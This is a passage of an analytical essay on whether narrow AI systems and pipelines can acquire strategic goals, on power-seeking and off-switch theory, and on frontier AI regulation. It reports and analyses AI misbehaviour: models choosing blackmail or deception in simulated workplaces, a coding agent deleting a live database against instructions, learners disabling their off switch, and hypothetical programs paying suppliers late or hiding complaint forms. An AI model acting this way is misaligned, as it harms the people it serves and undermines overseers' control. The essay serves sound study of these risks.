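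A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. Over two months, Northwestern University (2026) used about 20 million posts to compare an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The third feed cut people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### The metric, the user or the machine

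These results show that ranking affects what people see and, at least briefly, how they feel, but not that a recommender learned to change anyone. A harmful feed has three possible explanations, and more than one often applies.

The simplest explanation is the company's choice of metric. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. A system like this can promote anger without any plan, because angry tweets get replies. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) traces the incentive to advertisers, who pay platforms for attention. However, the link between hostility and engagement may be less direct. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but that political posts in general got more than other posts. A ranking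 that favours political posts will therefore promote hostile ones too.

Users' own choices matter too. Milli and colleagues cite research which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, after many people had blamed the site's recommendations. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. The drop in partisanship came mainly from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Over time, users' choices are also hard to separate from the ranking, since people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

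Learned steering, in which training teaches a system to change people because the change is rewarded, has the least evidence from real platforms. The distinguishing sign would be a system showing people something that gets fewer clicks now because it will lead to more later, as in the example of A and B. An audit of one day's feed can't detect this trade-off.

Even a record of rising clicks wouldn't settle whether a recommender system had changed its users' tastes. Suppose nobody's tastes change, but half of users click on B 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The first showing gets clicks from 50% of users. If the system then shows B again only to those who clicked, 82% of them click the second time. The click rate rises because the system has selected mostly people who already liked B. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a related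 effect. If a system underestimates someone's interest in a category, it rarely shows that category and so doesn't collect the clicks that would correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that promotes the category can correct it, and the person's feed then stays different after the campaign ends.

A platform could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning users to two versions of its recommender, one trained with γ at 0 and the other with γ at 0.95. After some months, researchers would offer both groups the same varied selection of items outside the app and compare their choices. A difference would mean that the longer horizon had changed people's tastes and not just the system's knowledge of them. To show that the change was strategic, researchers would also have to find the early sacrifice and check that it disappeared when they retrained the recommender on simulated users with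 fixed tastes. Outsiders would need the platform's cooperation for most of this, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to request some data.

Setting γ to 0 everywhere would not be a complete safeguard. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare ranking algorithms in live tests to find the ones that keep users coming back. This resembles the selection step in population-based training, except that the company's staff do the selecting. A version that happens to change people's tastes in a way that brings them back more often can win such a test, even though the program itself is optimized only for the next click.

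## Can a pipeline of narrow parts act as a single agent?

Many automated pipelines combine parts that could not do the job alone. In Kuaishou's video feed, for example, one program weights the predictions of others. A pipeline might use one program to predict, another to plan, a database to store records, and another program to place orders or send money. Whether the whole pipeline pursues a goal depends on how people have connected and rewarded its parts.

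### A purchasing pipeline

Suppose a supermarket chain buys from 2,000 small suppliers through four programs, which share a database of past orders, payments and prices:

| Program | Job | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Predicts next month's sales of each product | Trained on past sales to predict accurately |
| Orderer | Places the orders | Fixed formula: forecast plus a reserve, minus stock |
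| Payer | Checks invoices and sends the money | Fixed rule: pay after 30 days |
| Renegotiator | Chooses what to propose when a contract comes up for renewal | Reinforcement learner, rewarded for the discount it obtains |

The chain as a whole has no goal. The orderer and the payer would follow the same rules even if the company were heading for bankruptcy. The forecaster can affect its own results, because a low forecast leads to a small order, the shelf empties early, and the low sales seem to confirm the forecast. But this feedback loop doesn't require the forecaster to have a goal. The renegotiator does pursue discounts, but nothing else, and only by choosing among the proposals on its list.

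Now suppose the company makes two changes that both look sensible. It rewards the renegotiator for lowering the total cost of buying from each supplier, late fees included. It also lets the renegotiator choose whether the payer settles invoices after 30 days or 90. A supplier that sells the chain $100,000 of goods a month comes up for renewal, and the renegotiator asks for 6% off next year's prices, worth $72,000. Suppliers that are short of cash accept more readily:

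| Payments before the renewal | Late fees | Chance that the supplier accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $0 | 20% | $14,400 |
| Late | $3,000 | 60% | $40,200 |

The renegotiator can therefore learn to pay late in the months before a renewal without understanding cash flow. It needs a record that connects payment dates with later discounts, a planning horizon long enough to cover both, and enough experience. It would learn almost nothing from one supplier's annual renewal. But if it tries late payment on 5% of the suppliers, it gets 100 cases a year, and about 60 of those suppliers accept a discount instead of about 20.

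This behaviour would pass the intervention test. If a bank began lending to the suppliers, so that late payment no longer affected their answers, the company would gain only $11,400 by paying late, and a renegotiator that was still learning would go back to paying on time. The behaviour is also strategic, because it is worthwhile only because of how the suppliers respond. It uses all four programs, but the goal comes from the renegotiator. If the company replaced the renegotiator with a fixed list of proposals, the goal would disappear, even if the other three programs were unchanged.

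A goal could also come from outside the chain, through the same kind of selection that spreads a profitable pricing rule among firms. Suppose all four programs follow fixed rules, but head office copies the settings of whichever region spends least. If one region happens to pay late before renewals, its settings would spread.

### A goal that belongs to neither part

Two programs can also pursue something together that neither pursues alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of actor-critic algorithms, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so neither is optimised for the reward itself.

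Suppose two such programs share the renegotiator's job. The critic predicts that a bulk discount will save $5,000 and a longer contract $3,000, so the actor requests bulk discounts. Suppliers then reduce their bulk discounts, which now save only $1,000. Retraining lowers the critic's estimate to $1,000, and the actor switches to longer contracts. The pair has changed its behaviour to keep costs down. If the company stopped retraining the critic, the actor would keep requesting bulk discounts.

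Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could treat such a pair as a single agent, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that a model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly predicts how the pair responds to interventions. Anyone who audits software piece by piece could miss the pair's incentive to manipulate the state of the world, because a standard analysis of the separate parts suggests that neither has one.

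They also prove that the whole is not an agent, except in the trivial sense in which anything is, if two conditions hold. The first is that no part's decision rule ever changes in response to the rest of the system. The second is that the description of the whole preserves every distinction in the information its decisions depend on. The second condition is needed because a fixed rule can look like a changing one if the description omits something the rule depends on. For example, an orderer with a fixed rule to buy more umbrellas in winter than in summer would seem to change its policy during the year if the description left out the season.

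Under those conditions, fixed programs can't form an agent, no matter how many there are or how tightly people link them. This is consistent with the flash crashes, where linked fixed rules did great damage without aiming at it. It also means the supermarket's fixed-rule version is goal-directed only if head office's adjustments count as part of the system.

When the parts do adapt, the way they are joined affects whether the whole behaves like an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the countries used median voting, treating them as agents reduced the prediction error by 89%, compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it made the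 predictions 9% worse. A country whose policy depends on one random citizen doesn't behave much like an agent, even though every citizen does.

### Firms, strikers and software

Philosophers have debated for decades when a group is an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), which builds on a 2011 book by List and Philip Pettit, sets out three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List and Pettit's examples of group agents are companies, trade unions, churches and universities, according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016).

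List argues that such groups really are agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. For instance, economists model a firm as a profit-maximiser, and the model may fit firms better than it fits any human. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or even to workers on strike, who act together but still decide individually.

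By this standard, two pricing programs that keep prices high because each would respond to the other's price cut are more like strikers than like a firm. The supermarket's pipeline is a harder case, because its database represents the world, its reward stands in for a preference, and it acts on both. But an engineer could explain the late payments by looking at the renegotiator alone, so we don't need to treat the whole pipeline as a second agent. The actor-critic pair is a stronger candidate for a single agent, because the two halves together pursue something that is in neither half's objective.

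### Termites, robots and a guessing game

Hammond and colleagues distinguish between the capabilities and the goals that could emerge from a group of AI systems. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and the goal of building a mound predicts the colony's behavior much better than it predicts any one termite's.

Hammond and colleagues cite a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination. The swarm can do what no single robot can, but that doesn't show that it has a goal in the sense of the intervention test. If the robots' rules are fixed, they would keep building the same way even after the blocks began to crumble.

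In one hypothetical example of an emergent goal, a social network runs many moderation bots, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, and together the bots systematically shift users' political views. The shift could be a side effect rather than a goal. To show that the bots were pursuing it as a group, someone would have to block one route to it and see whether they found another.

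In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models, and no examples in simpler systems that posed an obvious risk. Later work has produced better tests but no clear case. Jørgensen, Hammond and colleagues illustrate their theory with a standard algorithm and a simulated vote rather than a deployed system.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all guess the same number often fail at this game, because their total is always a multiple of ten. To reach a target of 73, they need different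 guesses, such as seven 7s and three 8s.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. One set gave only the rules, one also gave each agent a personality, and one added advice to think about what other agents might do. Only the groups with that advice developed stable, complementary roles that served the shared target, but they did not succeed significantly more or less often than the others. Agents based on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning loops.

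This is decent evidence that language models can coordinate without talking to each other, at least in one small game. It is not evidence of an emergent goal, because the experimenter gave every agent the same goal at the start. The coordination also wasn't entirely spontaneous, since it required a prompt.

### The patchwork hypothesis

A group might become very capable without acquiring a goal of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with this possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform any task that people routinely can, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI and trace the idea partly to Drexler's network of AI services.

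Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the assignment. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Their case for expecting such networks is mostly economic. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and this creates a market for specialists. Common communication standards make agents easier to combine. General ability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning work. People might not notice at first, because standard tests examine one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems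 their members can't, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

They say this concerns large future networks, not present ones. They also see an advantage in it, because regulating transactions between agents may be easier than understanding what happens inside one enormous model.

The hypothesis is plausible as a claim about capability. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reaches a similar position from a different direction, arguing that a collection of specialised experts would count as general intelligence because human intelligence is itself mostly a collection of narrow skills. But a network could have every skill without pursuing any goal of its own. A large city has people who can do almost any job, but that doesn't show that the city as a whole has a plan.

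The parts in the financial example are also less narrow than they look. An agent that can take an unfamiliar task, break it into steps, assign each step and write up the results is already fairly general. If that agent is a language model, the example shows a general-purpose model using tools rather than narrow programs becoming general by being connected.

Long chains also have a reliability problem. If ten parts each work correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain works correctly only about 60% of the time. Parts that check each other's work can improve on this, but checking adds cost, and low cost was the reason to use specialists. A single model may also become more capable than the network. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' limit at tasks that would take a programmer under three hours, and newer models have gone well beyond that.

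### Processes that outlast their participants

A market can behave persistently even if no participant intends the result. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) starts with a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step.

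The main example is a story about companies that adopt software to do their managers' jobs. Companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because people slow deals down, until they form a "production web" that no longer depends on human workers or customers. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, in which engineers are replaced before managers or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and all of them end the same way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argued in a comment as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

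*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger, in which people lose control step by step rather than in a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues think their scenario matches an earlier account in which competition drives institutions to automate internally, and then to prefer deals with other automated companies, because both are faster.

Critch declines to call these processes agents, and this seems right. A market can look goal-directed under the intervention test. If a government banned automated managers, companies might rename them "advisers" and approve everything they recommended. But each company would be protecting its own profit, and nothing in the production web requires a company to lose money for the good of the web. In the supermarket's pipeline, by contrast, the payer ran up $3,000 in late fees so that the renegotiator could gain much more.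 When one part takes a loss that only another part recovers, it is a reasonable sign of a goal that belongs to the whole.

So these accounts describe incentives among firms, some of which may use goal-directed software. The distinction between such incentives and a single agent affects the remedy more than the harm. If one supermarket started paying its suppliers on time, its costs would rise and a rival that still paid late could undercut it, so repairing one firm's software would achieve little. A law requiring prompt payment would change the incentive for every supermarket at once. Critch likewise recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safe.

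Both scenarios face serious objections. A company whose software faithfully served its owners could automate just as thoroughly and compete just as well, so it isn't obvious how the owners' interests would be lost. Critch answers that the boards of such companies would gradually become unable to tell whether the software was serving people or only appeasing them, which is possible but speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A society in serious disorder might stop paying for better AI.

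### A general-purpose part in a narrow product

Businesses now put general-purpose language models inside products that do one job, such as buying supplies or handling complaints. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model breaks a task into steps, chooses tools, checks the result and tries something else after an error, often with a memory that lasts between tasks. One component can then supply much of the prediction and planning that a traditional pipeline spreads over several.

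Suppose the supermarket replaces its renegotiator with a language model and tells it to reduce costs. The purpose-built learner needed about a hundred late payments to discover that they helped. The language model could propose late payment at its first renewal, because its training text includes the fact that companies short of cash accept worse terms.

Taking away the model's control over payment dates might not help, because a model that can send email could ask someone in accounts to hold back an invoice. More generally, it could get done whatever people will do when asked. The model also has the broad knowledge that strategic awareness requires. The supermarket's managers might still describe the product as software that negotiates with suppliers.

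Purpose-built parts can also learn the wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment in which programs learned to play a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the programs skilfully avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is a real counterpart to the imagined maze program that learned to seek red things instead of doors. But such a program can pursue its mistaken goal only inside the game.

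The owner can tell a language model not to pay suppliers late, and an instruction can discourage it from colluding on prices, but such instructions are not fully reliable. Pierucci and colleagues describe simulated workplaces in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose deception or blackmail when it seemed to serve their objective or keep them running. Some did so while acknowledging that it broke the rules. The researchers designed these situations to pressure the models, so the results show what the models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

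In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, after he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones.

The deletion looks like a serious error by a system with too much access rather than a strategic act, since it achieved nothing for the task or the agent. But the error was possible only because one part of the product could decide on its own which commands to run, and an instruction in plain English failed to stop it. Replit then blocked the agent's access to the live data, which works whether the next attempted deletion is a mistake or a step toward some goal.

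## What would turn learned strategy into a large-scale danger?

A narrow system could become dangerous on a large scale in two ways. Its learned behaviour could extend beyond its task, affecting first other people in the same market, then its operators, and finally the wider world. Or the system could stay within its task while controlling something that millions of people depend on.

The first route has four steps:

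| Behaviour | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted means within the task | A delivery program refuses hard orders | A flawed score, an action that exploits the flaw, and enough trial and error |
| Strategy towards others in the same market or platform | A pricing program keeps prices high because its rival would answer a cut | Experience of how others respond, and usually a horizon long enough to count their response |
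| Action aimed at its own operators | A program prevents its owner from switching it off | Some way to anticipate what the operators will do, and an action that affects it |
| Action beyond the domain | A stock-ordering program acquires money or computing power for other uses | A broad model of the world, and open-ended actions such as sending email or running code |

Narrow learners have refused, gamed and colluded, at least in simulations. Acting against their operators or outside their domain is much harder for them, mainly because it usually requires strategic awareness, meaning a world model that includes the system's own operators and power over them.

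Carlsmith offers a rough test for strategic awareness. A system must be able to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that knowledge when it makes plans. A language model that can write a good essay about off switches doesn't qualify if the essay's contents never affect the model's actions.

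Strategic awareness matters because it lets a system work out a strategy without practice. A pricing program can try a price thousands of times, but an owner who catches a program blocking its off switch is unlikely to allow a second attempt. A system that understands off switches could work out what to do the first time, while one that doesn't would need to face the same situation repeatedly. Ofria's digital organisms evaded his test without any model of him, but only because he ran the same test on every mutant.

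### Why so many goals favour staying on

An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve many other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, but that some intermediate goals would serve most final goals. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't calculate them once someone has switched it off.

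Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simple case, a machine has two actions. One switches it off for good, and the other lets it choose among three permanent end states, A, B and C. Suppose we know nothing about the machine's goal, so we draw the values of all four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so being off is best for a quarter of the possible goals and avoiding shutdown is best for the other three quarters. With 99 end states instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be best for 99% of goals.

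None of these goals mentions survival. A machine that most values B avoids being switched off because it can't reach B afterwards.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the greatest discounted reward obtainable from s onwards and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E means the average over possible goals, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. If the values in the small example lie evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state that leads to A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

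The theorems also hold when the outcomes' values have different distributions. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest value falls on "off" in only six of them. More generally, suppose the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and the machine can't reach either set in any other way. The action with more options is then better in at least as many of these assignments as it is worse.

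In Pac-Man, a larger example, being caught by a ghost leads to one permanent "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of lasting outcomes available. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most are very different from the real score.

These theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

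### Why a chess engine lets you unplug it

A chess engine's possible outcomes are all positions on a board. The engine avoids checkmate, which is the game's version of shutdown, and often keeps its pieces free to move, so the theorem's logic can apply inside the game. But board positions don't represent someone switching the engine off, and the engine can't prevent that with a legal move.

The same is true of the simple price-setters that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Each program's table had no row for a situation where its owner was about to switch it off, and no column for an action that would stop the owner. Even a program that optimised the table perfectly would do nothing to prevent shutdown, however much future profit it would lose.

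Shutdown can still indirectly affect what a program learns. Suppose an owner suspends a pricing program for a week whenever it attracts more than 50 complaints, and the lost profit lowers the program's reward. If the program has access to the number of complaints, it can learn to lower its prices as the count nears 50, which is probably what the owner wanted. If it also controls which customers see the complaints form, it can learn to hide the form from those it overcharges. Hiding the form interferes with the owner's control, even though the program has no concept of an owner.

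### Learning rules and off switches

Whether a program learns to avoid interruption also depends on how it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) compares Q-learning with a similar algorithm called Sarsa. Q-learning updates each estimate as if the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value, whereas Sarsa uses the next action actually taken.

Suppose an operator sometimes overrides the program's choice of action. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to assign lower values to situations where overrides are common. Q-learning values those situations as if the program would be free to choose.

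In one example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. A program can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 per step without being overridden. Or it can go somewhere with a reward of 1 per step, but where the operator overrides it at least half the time and an overridden step gives no reward. Staying is worth 1.8. Going is worth 2 without overrides, but at most 1.75 with them. Sarsa takes the overrides into account, so it learns to stay away from the operator, while Q-learning ignores them and learns to go.

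Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning already has this property. Sarsa gains it if, after an override, its update uses an action that its own policy would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised learner, far too demanding to run on any real computer, can be made safely interruptible. So great intelligence doesn't by itself guarantee that a system will resist being switched off.

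To keep overrides from distorting what a program learns, they must leave it enough freedom to keep exploring, and the software must treat an override as a change in the program's action rather than an event in the world. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in. If the robot's records show only that half its trips outside earned nothing, it has a reason to stay indoors.

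Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several learning rules on a small grid where a program could disable its own off switch on the way to a goal. Q-learning and a corrected form of Sarsa did not learn to disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries variants of a whole policy and moves towards those that get the most reward, did. The difference was whether the quantity that the rule optimises includes the effects of interruption. Earlier researchers had suspected that the problem came from learning the value of one's own current policy, but corrected Sarsa does that too.

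The program acted against its operator's control without strategic awareness. It could do so because the switch was a square on the grid that it could move to, and because training lasted 100 million steps. The evolution strategy's result is more worrying for business, because firms also keep whatever earns most. A company could train 20 pricing programs by Q-learning, suspend each one whenever complaints rise, and keep the most profitable. Choosing by profit would favour any program that happened to avoid suspension, even though the learning rule took no account of suspensions.

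### Do random goals tell us anything?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and finds that much less follows than Bostrom supposed. In any single choice between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow does find three biases:

- Among three or more acts, random desires somewhat favour those whose results are more certain. In one illustration, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.
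- They often favour keeping one's present desires. Suppose a machine that keeps its desires can later choose A or B, while one that changes them will certainly choose A. If the three possible outcomes are equally uncertain, keeping wins two times in three.
- They favour choices that allow more choices later.

The last bias explains the three-quarters example. "Off" would rank above B alone half the time, but it has to rank above all of A, B and C.

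Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival. For example, a machine might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of destruction. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so a machine with random desires would tend to play. Gallow also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because of the time and risk involved. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", but accepts that the biases may give some reason to worry.

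One reply is that control gained early can serve almost any later goal, so most random goals would favour gaining it first. Gallow answered that it matters whether the machine commits to a plan at the outset or decides afresh at each stage, and was not at all confident about what random desires would favour if it decides at each stage. That case remains open because the answer depends on what the machine must give up to gain control and what other options it has.

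Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting a machine's behaviour by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a "Dreamland", a sealed network of states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the small example, the best of the 12 possible outcomes lies inside it for three quarters of goals. The theorem then suggests that most machines would go there voluntarily, which would give engineers an easy remedy. If we reply that a clever machine would see the nine states as versions of the same thing and value them alike, we are no longer using the number of states to predict behaviour.

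I think this is a serious objection to predicting behaviour from the count. It is a weaker objection to the ordinary observation that a machine with a particular unfinished task has a reason to keep running.

For narrow systems, it mostly doesn't matter what most random goals would favour, because the owner knows what the reward is. A pricing program that earns $500 a day would lose $3,500 if it were suspended for a week. It therefore has an instrumental reason to avoid suspension, but in the usual design it cannot recognise or act on that reason.

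### Wanting some power, and wanting it at any cost

Thorstad also objects that an argument for catastrophe must show that machines would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with countries, which can seek power without destroying every rival, since they may also place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

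This defence works only if the system has other values that compete with power. Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. A stated refusal is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power, and leading models chose blackmail in simulated workplaces, which suggests that such understanding may not restrain them. A program trained only to make a profit has no moral understanding, but it is restricted to a short list of inputs and actions. A product built around a language model largely lacks that restriction, so its safety depends on the model's values, its instructions and limits on its access.

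The AI researcher Katja Grace questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that advanced systems will be goal-directed in the sense the argument needs. Carlsmith reports that Grace often uses the example of fire. A fire produces a certain kind of outcome fairly reliably, and so meets many proposed definitions of an agent, but nobody thinks it plans. In a 2022 essay, Grace argued that businesses have good reasons to want systems that pursue goals in the weak sense of doing a job competently, but that these are not clearly reasons to build systems that pursue one objective regardless of the consequences.

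Carlsmith's account avoids part of this objection. It requires a system to make plans using a model of the world, which rules out fires and thermostats, but it doesn't require the system to maximise anything. The 2022 extension of Turner's theorems also covers decision-makers that don't maximise. But neither reply shows that competent business software will include its own operators in its plans. Grace's objection seems strongest for narrow systems, where a company can usually get the competence it wants from a program that models only stock, routes or prices.

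### Harm from reach alone

The second route to large-scale danger requires no wider goals, and sometimes no goals at all. Carlsmith thinks harm without power-seeking is easier to contain because it is limited by the power the system already has, and the system won't resist when people intervene. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't seek to spread.

That is reassuring for a shop's pricing program, but less so for a system that already controls a great deal, does harm faster than people can respond, or can't be switched off without causing harm.

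A local fault in an electricity grid can spread a long way. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without the operators' knowledge, so they didn't realise how serious the first power-line failures were. The software had no objective, and it contributed to the blackout by failing to raise alarms.

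Card payments are a case where turning off a faulty system would do harm. Suppose a card network handles 200 million payments a day, and its fraud filter wrongly refuses one in a thousand, or 200,000. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in 20, the filter wrongly refuses 10 million a day, and some people can't buy food or fuel. Staff could turn the filter off, but fraudulent payments would then go through unchecked until someone repaired it. The network needs a simpler filter that it can switch to at once.

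Military warning systems leave people the least time to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Had the system been connected directly to the launch controls, the same error could have started a nuclear war. The program had no goals to correct, so the protection came from having a person between the alarm and the missiles.

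In these cases the danger comes from what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact, combined with the number of people affected. They distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, although either can leave developers without full control. One practical way to tell them apart is to see what happens after a repair. If engineers correct the faulty decision and the trouble ends, the cause was a fault with wide effects rather than agency. The main remedies for such faults are backup systems, limits on what one program controls, and a human check before irreversible actions. If the program instead finds another way to get the same reward, engineers also have to change the reward or the actions available to the program.

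Some systems could combine the two problems. Suppose a learning program runs a large fleet of grid batteries for profit. Electricity sells for $100 a unit on a normal evening and $1,000 during a shortage. The program could learn to buy 200 units at $150 each in the late afternoon, which helps cause a shortage, and sell them two hours later for $200,000, a gain of $170,000. If the grid operator banned afternoon charging, the program might learn to hold back power stored overnight. It could leave a city close to a blackout every evening without having strategic awareness or knowing what a blackout is.

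## Do rules aimed at frontier laboratories miss these systems?

Much recent AI legislation covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It leaves out nearly every narrow system described so far, mostly on purpose. Older laws on trading, competition and online platforms cover many of those systems. But lawmakers wrote most of these older laws to deal with broken software or dishonest people, and a program that has learned a harmful strategy may involve neither.

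### How frontier rules choose their targets

Lawmakers identify frontier models by up to three features: how much computation was used to train the model, how general it is and how large its developer is. They count computation in operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has a legal duty.

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already law. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act appeared in the US Congress in June 2026. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its core provisions on frontier oversight into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July.

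| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Any size | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California, after amendments | Much as in California | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
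| FRONTIER Act, July text | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, at least $1 billion of AI spending and over $50 million of revenue; a stricter tier starts at $10 billion and $5 billion | Pending, and since revised |

Developers of models above the EU's stricter threshold have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which a State Assembly analysis calls "much narrower than its predecessor", requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is out of date in putting the law's 10²⁶ threshold far above any existing training run.

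For narrow systems, the generality clause matters more than the compute threshold. California's law and the July bill both define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. If a video platform trained a recommender with 10²⁷ operations, it would meet the compute threshold but still fall outside both texts. The EU's definition also excludes narrow systems. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is not general-purpose because it does only one kind of task well.

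The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which are close to the characteristics Chan and colleagues associate with agency. But the model must be general-purpose.

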